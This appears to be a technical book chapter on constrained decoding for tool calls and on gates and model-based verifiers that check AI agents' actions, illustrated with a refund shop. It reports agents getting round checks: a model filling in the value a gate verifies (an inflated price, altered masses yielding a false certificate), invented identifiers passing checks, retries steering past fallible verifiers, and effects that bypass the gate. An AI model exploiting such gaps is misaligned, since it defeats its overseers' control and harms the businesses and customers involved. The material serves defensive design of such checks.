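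| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Asking for JSON raised the accuracy of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy for all three, although the gpt-oss result is noisier than the others. An average loss of 1.6 points across many models can hide a 25-point loss in one of them.

In an earlier run of this experiment, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% with no format. Its thinking mode was on, and it reached the length limit while reasoning, before it answered. Someone who saw only the scores might have attributed the difference to the format.

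In the same book's function-call tests, described earlier, enforcement did not hurt this Llama model's results, probably because its calls were already valid and the mask had little to remove. Requiring a maths answer in JSON may leave the model less room to work through the problem, though the book does not establish the cause.

Lee also describes *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which found that enforcement made the output of models below 3 billion parameters fully valid while the accuracy of their answers fell. On a task resembling a calendar tool call, asking the model to follow a schema and enforcing the schema both gave valid output every time, but the two methods differed in how often the calls were correct when executed.

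That result seems odd at first, because a mask changes nothing when the decoder always picks the most likely token and every token it picks is already legal. So unless the prompts or settings also differed, the mask must have blocked something the validator accepted, such as prose before the JSON or a different order of fields. Developers should probably check their own systems for this mismatch, because a grammar often allows less than the schema it came from.

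### A test in which the model can decline

Lee tested the setting that *The Format Tax* had excluded. The model receives a request and ten tools, and must name the right tool or answer "None". The requests come from MetaTool, a benchmark that uses each request twice, once with a list that contains the right tool and once with ten other tools that don't fit. Lee drew 200 of these pairs and also tested them with the requests translated into Korean and the tools and instructions left in English.

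Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered every request under three conditions. The prompt was the same in every condition and always offered "None" as an answer.

1. In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens without restriction.
2. In the stopped condition, the decoder ended the answer at the first line break.
3. In the constrained condition, the answer was again one line, and the decoder allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

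With two languages and five repeats, this came to 36,000 requests. The decoder always picked the most likely token, so the repeats add much less information than new requests would. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and language | No tool fits: free | Stopped | Constrained | A tool fits: free | Stopped | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
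| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Constraining decoding improved tool selection in all six rows compared with the free condition. However, it lowered abstention accuracy, which measures how well a model recognises that it should not choose a tool, by more than chance would explain in four rows, and by 29.5 points at worst. Abstention accuracy did not clearly rise in any row.

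Whether a shop gains from this trade depends on its customers. If *q* is the share of messages that need no tool, the overall change in accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{tool}}+q\,\Delta_{\text{abstain}}$$

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in English, the constraint raised tool selection by 11.2 points and lowered abstention by 26.5, so it lowers overall accuracy when more than about 30% of messages need no tool. Many customer-service conversations probably exceed that share. An unnecessary order look-up does no harm, but an unnecessary refund costs $40 unless a gate stops it.

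### Why the stop rule and the grammar need separate tests

Besides limiting the tokens, a grammar determines where the answer ends. A test that compares only free and constrained answers measures both effects together. Lee's stopped condition splits the total:

$$A_{\text{constrained}}-A_{\text{free}}=(A_{\text{constrained}}-A_{\text{stopped}})+(A_{\text{stopped}}-A_{\text{free}})$$

For the smallest model in Korean, cutting the answer off at the first line break lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points, and the grammar raised it by 19.5, for a net change of −0.5 points. A test that compared only the model with neither change and the model with both would have shown almost no change.

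With constrained decoding, the 4-billion-parameter model's tool-selection score in English rose by 59.6 points. The stop rule alone, which ends the answer at the first line break and needs no grammar, produced 53.7 of those points. When this model answered freely, it tended to name several tools, and Lee's scoring counted such answers as wrong.

### Repaired answers and lost ones

Lee found that adding the grammar to the stopped condition turned 698 wrong answers on no-tool requests into correct abstentions. In 545 of these cases, the stopped answer had contained neither a tool name nor "None". In no case had the model already made the right decision and lost the point only because it mentioned things in the wrong order. Lee concludes that the grammar makes unreadable output readable but does not change the model's judgement.

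The counts support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. In the other 153 cases, the model gave a readable but wrong answer without the grammar and the right answer with it. The accuracies in the table also imply about 1,180 changes from correct abstentions to wrong answers among the 6,000 no-tool requests, even though "None" was available in every one. For the two smaller models, the share of no-tool requests on which the output named a tool was 17 to 24 points higher in the constrained condition than in the free one. Lee describes this as a shift in the threshold for calling a tool, which changes what the system decides, whether or not the model's judgement changes.

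The decoder always picks the most likely token, so a mask can change an answer only if the unmasked answer contains a forbidden token. The lost abstentions therefore probably began with text the grammar did not allow, such as a few words of explanation before "None". The mask would have blocked those words, and the most likely legal token would then have been the start of a tool's name.

An exploratory analysis in the same study fits this explanation. The penalty for a request was unrelated to how much probability the grammar removed from the first token until that amount reached about 48%, above which the penalty rose steeply. When forbidden tokens hold about half the probability, the most likely token is often one of them. The amount removed predicted which abstentions the two larger models lost, but it did not clearly do so for the smallest model.

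Before collecting the data, Lee also predicted that the constraint would eliminate more Korean abstentions than English ones. On requests a model had handled correctly in both languages, the smallest and largest models lost more English abstentions, and the middle one showed no clear difference.

These numbers may not carry over to a deployed assistant. Lee gave the models plain text to continue, but Qwen3's documentation describes only a chat format. Without constraints, the chat format cut the smallest model's unreadable answers in English from 48.5% to 1.8%, so most of the repairs would have been unnecessary there. The losses might not shrink as much, because in the chat format the models often began by restating the cue "tool:", which the grammar forbids. In that format, the median share of first-token probability outside the grammar was at least 85% for every model and language. Lee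 did not test constrained decoding in the chat format, the combination a developer would most likely deploy.

### Small models that decline better under a constraint

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of constraint to four other small models on MetaTool, again with "None" among the permitted answers. The table shows accuracy without and with the constraint.

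| Model | No suitable tool | Choosing among similar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% → 60.9% | 48.7% → 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% → 78.4% | 59.6% → 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.6% → 72.3% | 55.0% → 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5% → 66.2% | 61.5% → 66.3% |

Only Qwen2.5-3B lost abstentions. Both Llama models improved considerably, so the claim that constraints stop small models from abstaining is too broad. Models that abstained poorly without the constraint improved with it, while those that already abstained well stayed the same or got worse. Lee found a similar pattern in a looser comparison of sixteen models in two languages, where the grammar's effect was about 6 points less favourable for every extra 10 points of abstention accuracy in the stopped condition. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, since a model that rarely abstains correctly has few correct abstentions to lose.

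The four-model test compared only two conditions, a free prompt that asked for a tool and a brief explanation, and constrained output that allowed only a small JSON object. Some of the gains could therefore have come from shorter answers, as with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Another result from that study shows that invented tool names can't explain much of the gain in tool choice. When a search program replaced each invented name with the closest real one, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy among similar tools stayed at 48.7%, while the constraint raised it to 65.9%. More likely, the model had been answering "None" too often or naming several tools, and the constraint made it choose one. That would also explain why the constrained model did worse when no tool fitted.

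Lee and colleagues focused on a different remedy, PA-Tool, which renames the tools to suit the model. The model reads a tool's description and proposes 32 names for it, and PA-Tool picks the name with the most close variants among the other proposals. The idea is that a model can more easily choose a name it would have written anyway. Combined with the constraint, the new names raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on no-tool requests from 60.9% to 74.5%, recovering more than half of the loss. But they lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.5%, so a developer would have to test the renaming on each model.

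### A schema that blocks every tool call

The effects discussed so far are shifts in probability, but Lee describes a total failure of tool calling, documented in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The researchers gave open models a set of tools and required replies to follow a JSON schema. Every model had called tools reliably without the schema, but none called any with it.

The cause was that Qwen-family models start a tool call with a tag that begins with an angle bracket, and the schema's automaton had no state that allowed one. Further training did not help because the mask still removed the token.

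The shop could cause this failure by accident. Suppose its website displays replies from a JSON object with fields for the message and its language, and a developer enforces that schema on everything the assistant writes. The assistant would then write an apology for the broken lamp that fits the schema, but it would never issue the refund. Unlike the losses on MetaTool, this failure doesn't depend on the model's size or skill, so a better model would fail the same way if its tool calls passed through the same mask. A developer can test for it in minutes by sending a request that obviously needs a tool and checking whether the model calls one.

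### Reasoning before the call

If a mask harms decisions by blocking words the model would have written before deciding, letting the model write them first should help. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) varied the number of tokens that small models could use for unconstrained reasoning before a function call. The 200 tasks came from a part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, in which the model chooses among two to four functions and fills in the arguments.

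| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |

With 32 tokens of reasoning, about one sentence, the smallest model picked the wrong function from the list in 1.5% of tasks, down from 30.5%. Longer reasoning reversed the gain. With 256 tokens, the same model picked the wrong function in 28% of tasks and invented one in another 18%. The Qwen models always used their whole token allowance, while Phi-3-mini often stopped early, which may be why longer reasoning hurt its results less.

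Qi also tested a constraint on the function name. After the model reasoned freely, the program computed the probability of each candidate name, inserted the most likely one into the call, and let the model write the arguments without restriction.

| Reasoning tokens | 1.5B: free → forced name | 7B: free → forced name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% → 47.5% | 40.5% → 58.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% → 62.5% | 82.5% → 63.5% |
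| 256 | 25.0% → 58.0% | 18.0% → 33.5% |

Forcing the function name helped most where the model would otherwise have made a mistake. But after 32 tokens of reasoning, forcing the name lowered the larger model's score by 19 points, even though the chosen function was right in every task. All the failures were in the arguments, and in some of them the model left the call unfinished and began writing an unrelated prompt.

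Qi attributes this to the program supplying the name as fixed text instead of letting the model generate it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a language model computes essentially the same probabilities for the next token whether it wrote the preceding tokens or received them. It seems more likely that the inserted text differed from what the model would have written, in layout or in how it divided into tokens. A grammar covering the whole call would also have blocked the unrelated text. The 19-point loss is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of inserting text by hand than about full constrained decoding.

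Qi got better results with a less restrictive method, a prompt that asked the model to start its reasoning with the function's name and main arguments, and then write the call. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.0%, and neither model invented a function in its final call. The prompt didn't force the models to choose valid names, so the absence of invented functions is an observed result, not a guarantee. Every task required a call, so the results don't show whether a sentence of reasoning helps a model decline to make one.

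Two scores from different studies suggest that reasoning might improve the model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, without a constraint, on MetaTool's no-tool requests, and it answered 93.2% correctly. In Lee's free condition, which did not use thinking mode, the same model answered 77.0% correctly in English. The prompt format and the number of requests also differed, so reasoning may account for only part of the gap.

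### How far model size and task explain the results

How much constraints help depends more on the task than on the model's size. They help most when a call is always required and the model often gets its form wrong. The clearest case is the web-service study by Maninger and colleagues, where average correctness more than doubled. Each of its 395 synthetic tasks had one correct request, and the model only had to complete a line of code that already began the call, so it could not make the mistake of calling when it should have declined.

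Maninger and colleagues also tried adding the relevant documentation to the prompt, which changed what the models chose. The models invented fewer arguments, but when the prompt already supplied the address and method, average correctness fell by 3% because they started to include optional arguments that nobody had asked for. A mask permits such arguments because they are legal. Using the documentation together with the constraints raised the average gain in correctness to 332% on one version of the tasks and lowered it to 111% on the other. Several models did worse with both than with neither.

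Constraints do the most harm when the model should call no tool and has to answer immediately. In the tests above, that harm appeared in models of up to 4 billion parameters. It was smaller at 4 billion than at 1.7 billion, and neither of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost any abstentions on MetaTool. Size alone doesn't predict the effect, though, since two models with 3 billion parameters moved in opposite directions under the same constraint. Constraints can also harm larger models on tasks that need written reasoning, as Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point loss on maths problems shows.

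For frontier models, the best available argument is theoretical. By the earlier bound, a model that almost always writes a legal answer will choose almost the same tools with a mask as without one. Frontier models probably meet that condition for ordinary tool calls, but a constraint may still make them less likely to abstain when no tool is needed. Without a constraint, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models of 2025, answered only 84.3% of MetaTool's no-tool requests correctly, and GPT-4.1-mini answered 76.3%. Lee and colleagues applied the constraint only to the four small models.

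The evidence here does not include a direct test on a current frontier model. Such a test would run the same prompts with enforcement on and off, let the model reason freely in both conditions, and include requests with and without a suitable tool. A developer who rents such a model could run most of this test by switching the vendor's strict mode on and off, though the vendor's interface may not allow a separate test of the stop rule.

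### Constraining late and leaving a way to decline

When masking starts matters more than which grammar is used. If it starts only when a tool call opens, as in XGrammar-2, it doesn't change the chance of opening one at any point before that. The mask can still affect which tool the model names and what arguments it writes, but it can't turn a text reply into a tool call. For most assistants, this removes the problem that Lee measured, as long as no other schema blocks the opening tag.

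Some software needs an immediate label instead, such as a router that sends each message to one of several specialised assistants. Its list of permitted answers should include an option such as `no_tool`, because otherwise the model cannot decline. In Lee's results, abstention fell by up to 29.5 points even with such an option available, so the router should also let the model write a sentence before the constrained answer. If the surrounding code accepts only a single JSON object, the schema can put a short text field before the tool's name. Qi mentions reasoning inside the JSON as a possible solution but did not test it.

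The right amount of reasoning depends on the model. A limit of 32 tokens suited Qi's small models, but a model trained to reason at length may need far more, and cutting its reasoning off could cause the same kind of false result as the 27.2% score on the maths problems. The shop should choose the limit by testing on its own messages, and score messages that need a tool separately from those that don't. In Lee's study, the constraint raised scores by an average of 7.7 points on an equal mix of the two, even though it lowered them by an average of 14.7 points on the requests where the model should have done nothing.

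## Is a check outside the model really independent of it?

A gate that compares a refund with the order's price contains no model, but it can still depend on a model's output. Suppose a developer adds a `price` argument to `issue_refund` so that the gate can check the price without querying the database. The model could then request a $400 refund on the $40 lamp by giving its price as $400. The gate would compare the two numbers correctly and allow the payment.

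### When the model fills in the value the gate checks

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) studies this problem in a system called PHACT, in which a language model proposes a design and a physics engine written in ordinary code tests it against published equations. The engine can certify the design, reject it with an explanation so that the model can revise it, or report that the question is outside its scope. If several different designs all fail for the same physical reason, the system declares the goal impossible.

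One impossible goal concerns two bodies orbiting each other, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 times the Sun's. The model has to verify that their chirp mass, a quantity astronomers use to describe the gravitational waves from such a pair, is 50 solar masses. The true value is

$$M_c=\frac{(m_1m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}}=\frac{(36\times 29)^{3/5}}{65^{1/5}}\approx 28.1$$

so the system should refuse. But in one version of the checker, the model submits the masses together with the chirp mass it claims. It can replace the fixed masses with a pair that really does give 50, such as two bodies of about 57.4 solar masses each, and the engine will certify them. The physics is right, but it describes a different pair. The instruction to leave the masses alone appeared only in the prompt, which the engine doesn't read.

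To remedy this, the engine takes the fixed masses from the goal and computes the chirp mass itself. The model can write only the variables the goal leaves open, so it cannot change the masses or supply the answer. The table shows how often each version of the system certified an impossible goal.

| Test | Model submits the value | Engine derives the value |
|---|---|---|
| Three astrophysics goals, always picking the likeliest token (greedy decoding) | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
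| The same goals, with random sampling | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| The same goals, greedy, with a deliberate bug in the engine | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 impossible goals from five fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| The same 25 goals, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The right-hand column shows a total of no false certificates in 80 trials. The fair comparison is with the 12 in 80 that the system issued on the same four tests in the middle column, not with the 10 in 15. Those 15 trials were also five runs each of three goals, and Vyas and Stoev found that repeated greedy runs produced identical tool calls, so the 15 trials provide less evidence than 15 different goals would.

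Even zero in 80 trials would be modest evidence on its own, since a true rate of 3.7% would produce that result about one time in 20. The interface is a better reason to trust the remedy, because it gives the model no field in which to write the certified value. Vyas and Stoev therefore treat the trials as a test of their code rather than an estimate of a rate.

Replacing the model did change how useful the system was. Gemini obtained certificates for 44 of 50 feasible goals and Llama 3.3 70B for 33. Without the engine, both had produced valid designs for 52%, so testing the models alone would have missed this difference. It arose mostly because Llama often responded to the engine's correction by stating the right value in prose instead of submitting another call. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, never reached a verdict on any of the 25 impossible goals, so it obtained no false certificates,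 even from the version that had issued them to other models.

A derived value is only as accurate as the equations and inputs used to derive it. Vyas and Stoev point out that a certified drug formulation may still fail in the laboratory because of forces the equations leave out. They also wrote all the goals themselves, so the success rates may not hold for other people's problems.

For the shop, deriving the value means reading the price from the order database and the customer's identity from the login session. *NOMOS* applies the same principle, with a gate that accepts facts from tool results and the customer's messages but never from the model's statements. Facts that only the customer knows, such as that the lamp arrived broken, are harder to obtain this way. If the model turns the complaint into a damage claim, a gate that reads the claim still relies on the model indirectly. The shop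 could avoid this by asking the customer to file the claim through a form, though the customer could still lie.

### When the check is itself a model

Many company rules depend on what people said. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, counted 43 requirements in an airline's policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, an agent must get the customer's explicit agreement before booking a flight. The booking call is the same whether or not the customer agreed, so a check on the call alone gives the same result in both cases.

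Kang and colleagues work out how much accuracy such a check loses. Let *Y* be 1 if a call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, *A* the call, *H* the history, and *p* the probability of compliance given both. If the check gives each call a score *g(A)* between 0 and 1, the smallest average squared error it can achieve is

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(p\mid A)]$$

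The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that remains even when the full history is known, and the variance term is the error added by ignoring that history. If half of all identical booking calls come after a clear agreement and half come after none, the uncertainty term is 0, the variance term is 0.25, and a check that ignores the history can do no better than score every call 50%.

Agent-C avoids part of this loss because it keeps a record of earlier calls and their results. But it is hard to write code that decides whether "go on then" counts as agreement, and keyword lists fail when customers phrase things differently. Kang and colleagues therefore built PolicyGuard, which uses a language model as the verifier. Before any call that changes data, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool, then marks each requirement as met or not met. It then allows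 the call or blocks it with a message listing the unmet requirements.

They tested it on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and counted a task as a success only if the agent got it right in all four trials. The code-based alternative, ToolGuard, checks arguments without reading the conversation.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
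| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The agent should refuse 24 of the tasks, and with PolicyGuard all three agents refused them in every trial. The results depended heavily on the verifier's access to the conversation. When a simpler version of the verifier could not read the conversation, the agent completed none of 104 runs that required a change to a booking, compared with 26% when the verifier could read it.

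This is a good reason to prefer a fallible check to a deterministic one that can't see the relevant facts, but the perfect refusal score is not a guarantee. Kang and colleagues write that PolicyGuard "raises but does not guarantee policy adherence". On the benchmark's telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 with the verifier succeeded consistently on only 9 of 88 requests that broke the policy, compared with 8 without it.

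### Repeated attempts at an imperfect check

As with Ray's judges, a verifier's misses accumulate over attempts. If it independently misses 1% of forbidden calls, the chance that at least one of ten different attempts passes is about 9.6%, or about 3% with a limit of three attempts. A retry loop is therefore riskier with a fallible verifier than with a deterministic rule, which blocks a forbidden call every time. Error messages add to the risk, because a message that explains what was missing helps a model correct an ordinary mistake but can also steer a manipulated model towards a version that passes.

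The attempts have to differ in some way the verifier responds to. If a model resubmits the same call in the same conversation, a verifier that always picks the most likely token will probably make the same decision. Misses may also cluster, as failures did in the retry calculation. If a verifier always misses one kind of request that makes up 1% of all requests, and catches the rest, its average miss rate is 1% however many times a model repeats a request of the same kind. But an attacker who discovers which kind it misses can get those calls through every time.

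The shop can end a session after a few blocked calls and pass it to an employee. It can also add a second verifier for the same rule. The chance that both miss a forbidden call is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{one misses})\times P(\text{the other misses}\mid\text{one misses})$$

Two verifiers that each miss 1% of errors would together miss only 0.01% if they were independent, but could still miss 1% if they had the same blind spots. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a single underlying model can make several layers of protection fail together. Using different models helps only partly, because frontier models share much of their training data and the layers all examine the same plan.

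Kang and colleagues used the same model as agent and verifier in their main tests, and the check was still somewhat independent. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its score rose from 46% to 50%. It scored 58% when a separate verifier had to authorise the calls. With the verifier in place, false claims of authorisation in the customer's messages or in tool results lowered the number of tasks the agent correctly refused from 24 to between 21 and 23. Without the verifier, the agent correctly refused 16 to 18 under the same attacks.

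### Why an error rate belongs to a pair of models

A verifier's miss rate depends on the calls it receives as well as on its own skill. Let *w<sub>j</sub>* be the share of an agent's forbidden calls that are of kind *j*, and *b<sub>j</sub>* the verifier's miss rate for that kind. The overall miss rate is

$$\beta=\sum_j w_j\,b_j$$

Suppose a shop's verifier misses 0.5% of forbidden calls made before login and 20% of those with invented order numbers. If 98% of an agent's forbidden calls are made before login and the rest have invented order numbers, the verifier misses about 0.9% overall. If the shop switches to an agent whose forbidden calls are split evenly between the two kinds, the verifier misses about 10%, with the same weights and prompt.

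Replacing the verifier changes *b<sub>j</sub>* instead. Kang and colleagues tried this while keeping GPT 5.4 as the agent.

| Verifier | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that require refusal | 26 tasks that require action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4-mini | 26 | 22 | 4 |

The smaller verifier cut the cost of a trial by about 13% but lost half of the improvement. A difference of three tasks could be chance, but with two missed refusals, the record is no longer perfect.

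Changing the agent and verifier together also changed the results. On the tasks that required refusal, the verifier blocked all 14 data-changing calls by GPT 5.4, 3 of 4 by Sonnet 4.6 and 18 of 19 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet made only four such calls in 96 runs, too few to measure a miss rate. Kang and colleagues caution that not all of these calls broke the policy.

A developer can limit the dependence by using code for every check that code can settle, such as whether the amount is within the price, and using the verifier only for questions about language. The developer still has to measure the verifier's error rate on those questions again for each new pair of models.

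### Effects that never reach the gate

Moon and Varshney's proof depends on effect exclusivity, the assumption that no effect bypasses the verified interface. A support assistant's replies to customers usually break this assumption. If the model writes "we'll refund the full $52 by Friday", the customer will expect the refund, but the gate has nothing to inspect because the model made no tool call.

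PolicyGuard checks neither such promises nor calls that only read data, and *NOMOS* excludes rules about what an assistant may say. For deployments that need wider coverage, Kang and colleagues suggest running the verifier on every turn. That requires more model calls and applies a fallible check to every message. The shop could instead use ordinary code to write any sentence that states an amount, taking the amount from the payment record. A filter could then remove dollar figures from the model's own text, but it would miss promises without a figure, such as "you'll get back everything you paid".

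The assistant can also cause a payment indirectly. Suppose it may edit an order's status, and a nightly script pays every order marked "approved". Changing the status looks harmless, so the gate has no rule against it, and the script later makes the payment without going through the gate. Moving the check to the payment service would cover both the assistant and the script. But this works only for effects that have a single final point of control. There is no such point for a promise, or for a customer's address once the model has disclosed it to a stranger.

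Sometimes the developer builds a bypass into the loop. In the experiment reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the loop accepted the model's last proposal after three consecutive rejections by the verifier, so that the test could continue. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, and the experiment still counted any resulting violation. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in a live system a model could get any call executed after three consecutive rejections.

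### Permitted actions that add up to harm

The shop's policy lets the assistant refund a damaged item and also send a free replacement. If the model does both, the customer gets a new lamp and $40. Each call obeys its own rule, so the gate will catch the combination only if someone has written a rule about it. *NOMOS* reports a residual failure of this type, in which the agent diverted a payment to a known payee whom the policy permitted.

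In a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call this the gap between action-level and task-level safety. They argue that blocking unsafe actions is not enough, and that developers should measure the safe success rate:

$$\text{SSR}=\frac{\text{tasks completed correctly with no rule broken}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Their main evidence is a study in which Sah and colleagues ran two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. In one setting the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden proposals, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Many violations were "integrity leaks", in which the model used an invented identifier. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the model looked up an account under a placeholder name and postcode. The test environment accepted these details and counted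 the task as completed.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that agents look for other unsafe routes when a check blocks them. They also list the claim that enforcement reduces safe success among the field's principal findings, but the figures from Sah and colleagues don't support that claim.

| Model and tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with the policy rules |
|---|---|---|
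| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and it didn't fall when the researchers added one. The placeholder look-up also came from a run with no verifier, so blocking can't have caused it. The verifier at least doubled the number of tokens the agents used. It ran on the same model as the agent and probably missed many of the invented identifiers, since Sah and colleagues note that it is hard to determine from text alone where an identifier came from.

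Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study of one kind of task. Their review also has gaps, as a later check found that its screening had missed 11 relevant records.

An integrity leak is similar to the chirp-mass problem, because the tool relies on a value the model made up. Sah and colleagues propose Strict Grounding Gates, code that rejects any identifier no earlier tool call has returned, but they haven't tested the idea. As proposed, the gate wouldn't stop the placeholder case, because the look-up returned a real account number, which would count as grounded. The gate would also have to confirm that the name and postcode came from the customer.

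*PolicyGuide* (2026) extends the check to more of the task. Its verifier compares the conversation so far with a graph of the permitted workflow. Ordinary code stores the state of each request, so this record doesn't depend on the model's memory. But the verifier is still a language model, and the tests paired it with the agent's model. To catch the lamp problem reliably, the verifier would also need a graph that rules out a refund followed by a replacement.

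### Rules that don't mean what their authors intended

A policy can also fail because it was mistranslated. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o turned written descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A proof that an agent obeys a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. GPT-4o is an old model and planning problems are not refund policies, so the exact numbers matter less than the large gap between how often the output was well formed and how often it was correct.

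Kang and colleagues use this problem to defend their verifier. They argue that compiled rules may run deterministically, but translating the policy into rules also required interpretation, whereas PolicyGuard consults the original policy for every decision. That is a fair reply, but the shop translates a rule only once, and employees can review, test and correct the translation. A mistake stays the same until somebody fixes it, whichever model proposes the calls. A language-model verifier interprets the policy again at every call, so an employee who reviews one decision learns little about the next.

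### The case against a single layer

Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that no single layer of checks, however well built, can make an agent safe. Their example is a robot that must visit three rooms in a care home. Software can compare the plan with the home's policies before the robot observes anything. Detecting that a room is temporarily restricted requires current information about the building, and detecting that a resident has stepped into the corridor requires a check while the robot is moving.

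They therefore propose three layers, one for each stage. If *p<sub>U</sub>* is the probability that the policy layer works, *p<sub>O|U</sub>* the probability that the environment layer works when the policy layer has, and *p<sub>F|OU</sub>* the same for the movement layer given the other two, then

$$P(\text{safe})=p_U\cdot p_{O|U}\cdot p_{F|OU}$$

Multiplying three probabilities of 99% gives about 97%. Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean a bound on a probability like this one, and they accept that a new model requires new estimates of every factor. All three layers have to work, so if their failures tend to coincide, fewer runs contain a failure. Shared failures have the opposite effect on duplicate verifiers.

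Timing matters for refunds too, because an early check can find an open claim that another conversation pays a moment later. But a gate inside the payment transaction can read the policy, the history and the current state of the order together, and a refund has no physical movement to monitor. Bensalem and colleagues anticipate the reply that one such gate is enough, and say that a single component able to certify everything has in effect rebuilt the stages inside itself. If so, their argument is strong against a single check made too early, but weaker against a single gate inside the payment transaction.

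### What the defenders claimed

Builders of deterministic gates can answer that they promised only to enforce stated rules at a stated boundary. Vyas and Stoev limit their certificate to the engine's equations, and Moon and Varshney list effect exclusivity among their assumptions. The refund limit in Brooker's example caps the shop's losses on 1,000 orders at $40,000, and nobody claimed that it would send the right refund to the right customer. Neither critique reports a case in which a correctly working deterministic gate let through a call that broke one of its rules, and the verifier that Sah and colleagues tested was a language model.

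This answer seems right to me as a defence of the guarantee, but it concedes the critics' practical point. "100% compliance" covers only the rules the shop wrote, and a manager may reasonably take it to mean more. Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring safe success alongside blocked actions and keeping a person in the loop for high-stakes decisions. For the shop, that means comparing a sample of finished conversations with what each customer was owed. This would reveal the customer who received both a lamp and $40, and the shop could then add a rule that the gate enforces whichever model is running.

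## What has to be redone when the model is replaced

A gate that works with any model will probably outlast several of them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets the minimum notice before a shutdown at six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, though OpenAI may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In April 2026, OpenAI scheduled an October shutdown for gpt-4-0613, the 2023 model that had scored below 40% on OpenAI's schema benchmark. The recommended replacement may not last long either. When OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, it recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which it shut down five months later. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's identifier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, every request to that model now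 returns an error.

A provider can also remove a model from a product while keeping it in the API. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI gave one month's notice that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, its programming agent, for users who sign in through ChatGPT. In its release notes, OpenAI told teams to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks that used the model.

A business dispute sometimes sets the date by which a model must be replaced. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool, on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, now called Grok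 Build, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports. Cursor's users could not have known in September that access would continue, so a careful team would have tested a replacement that it turned out not to need.

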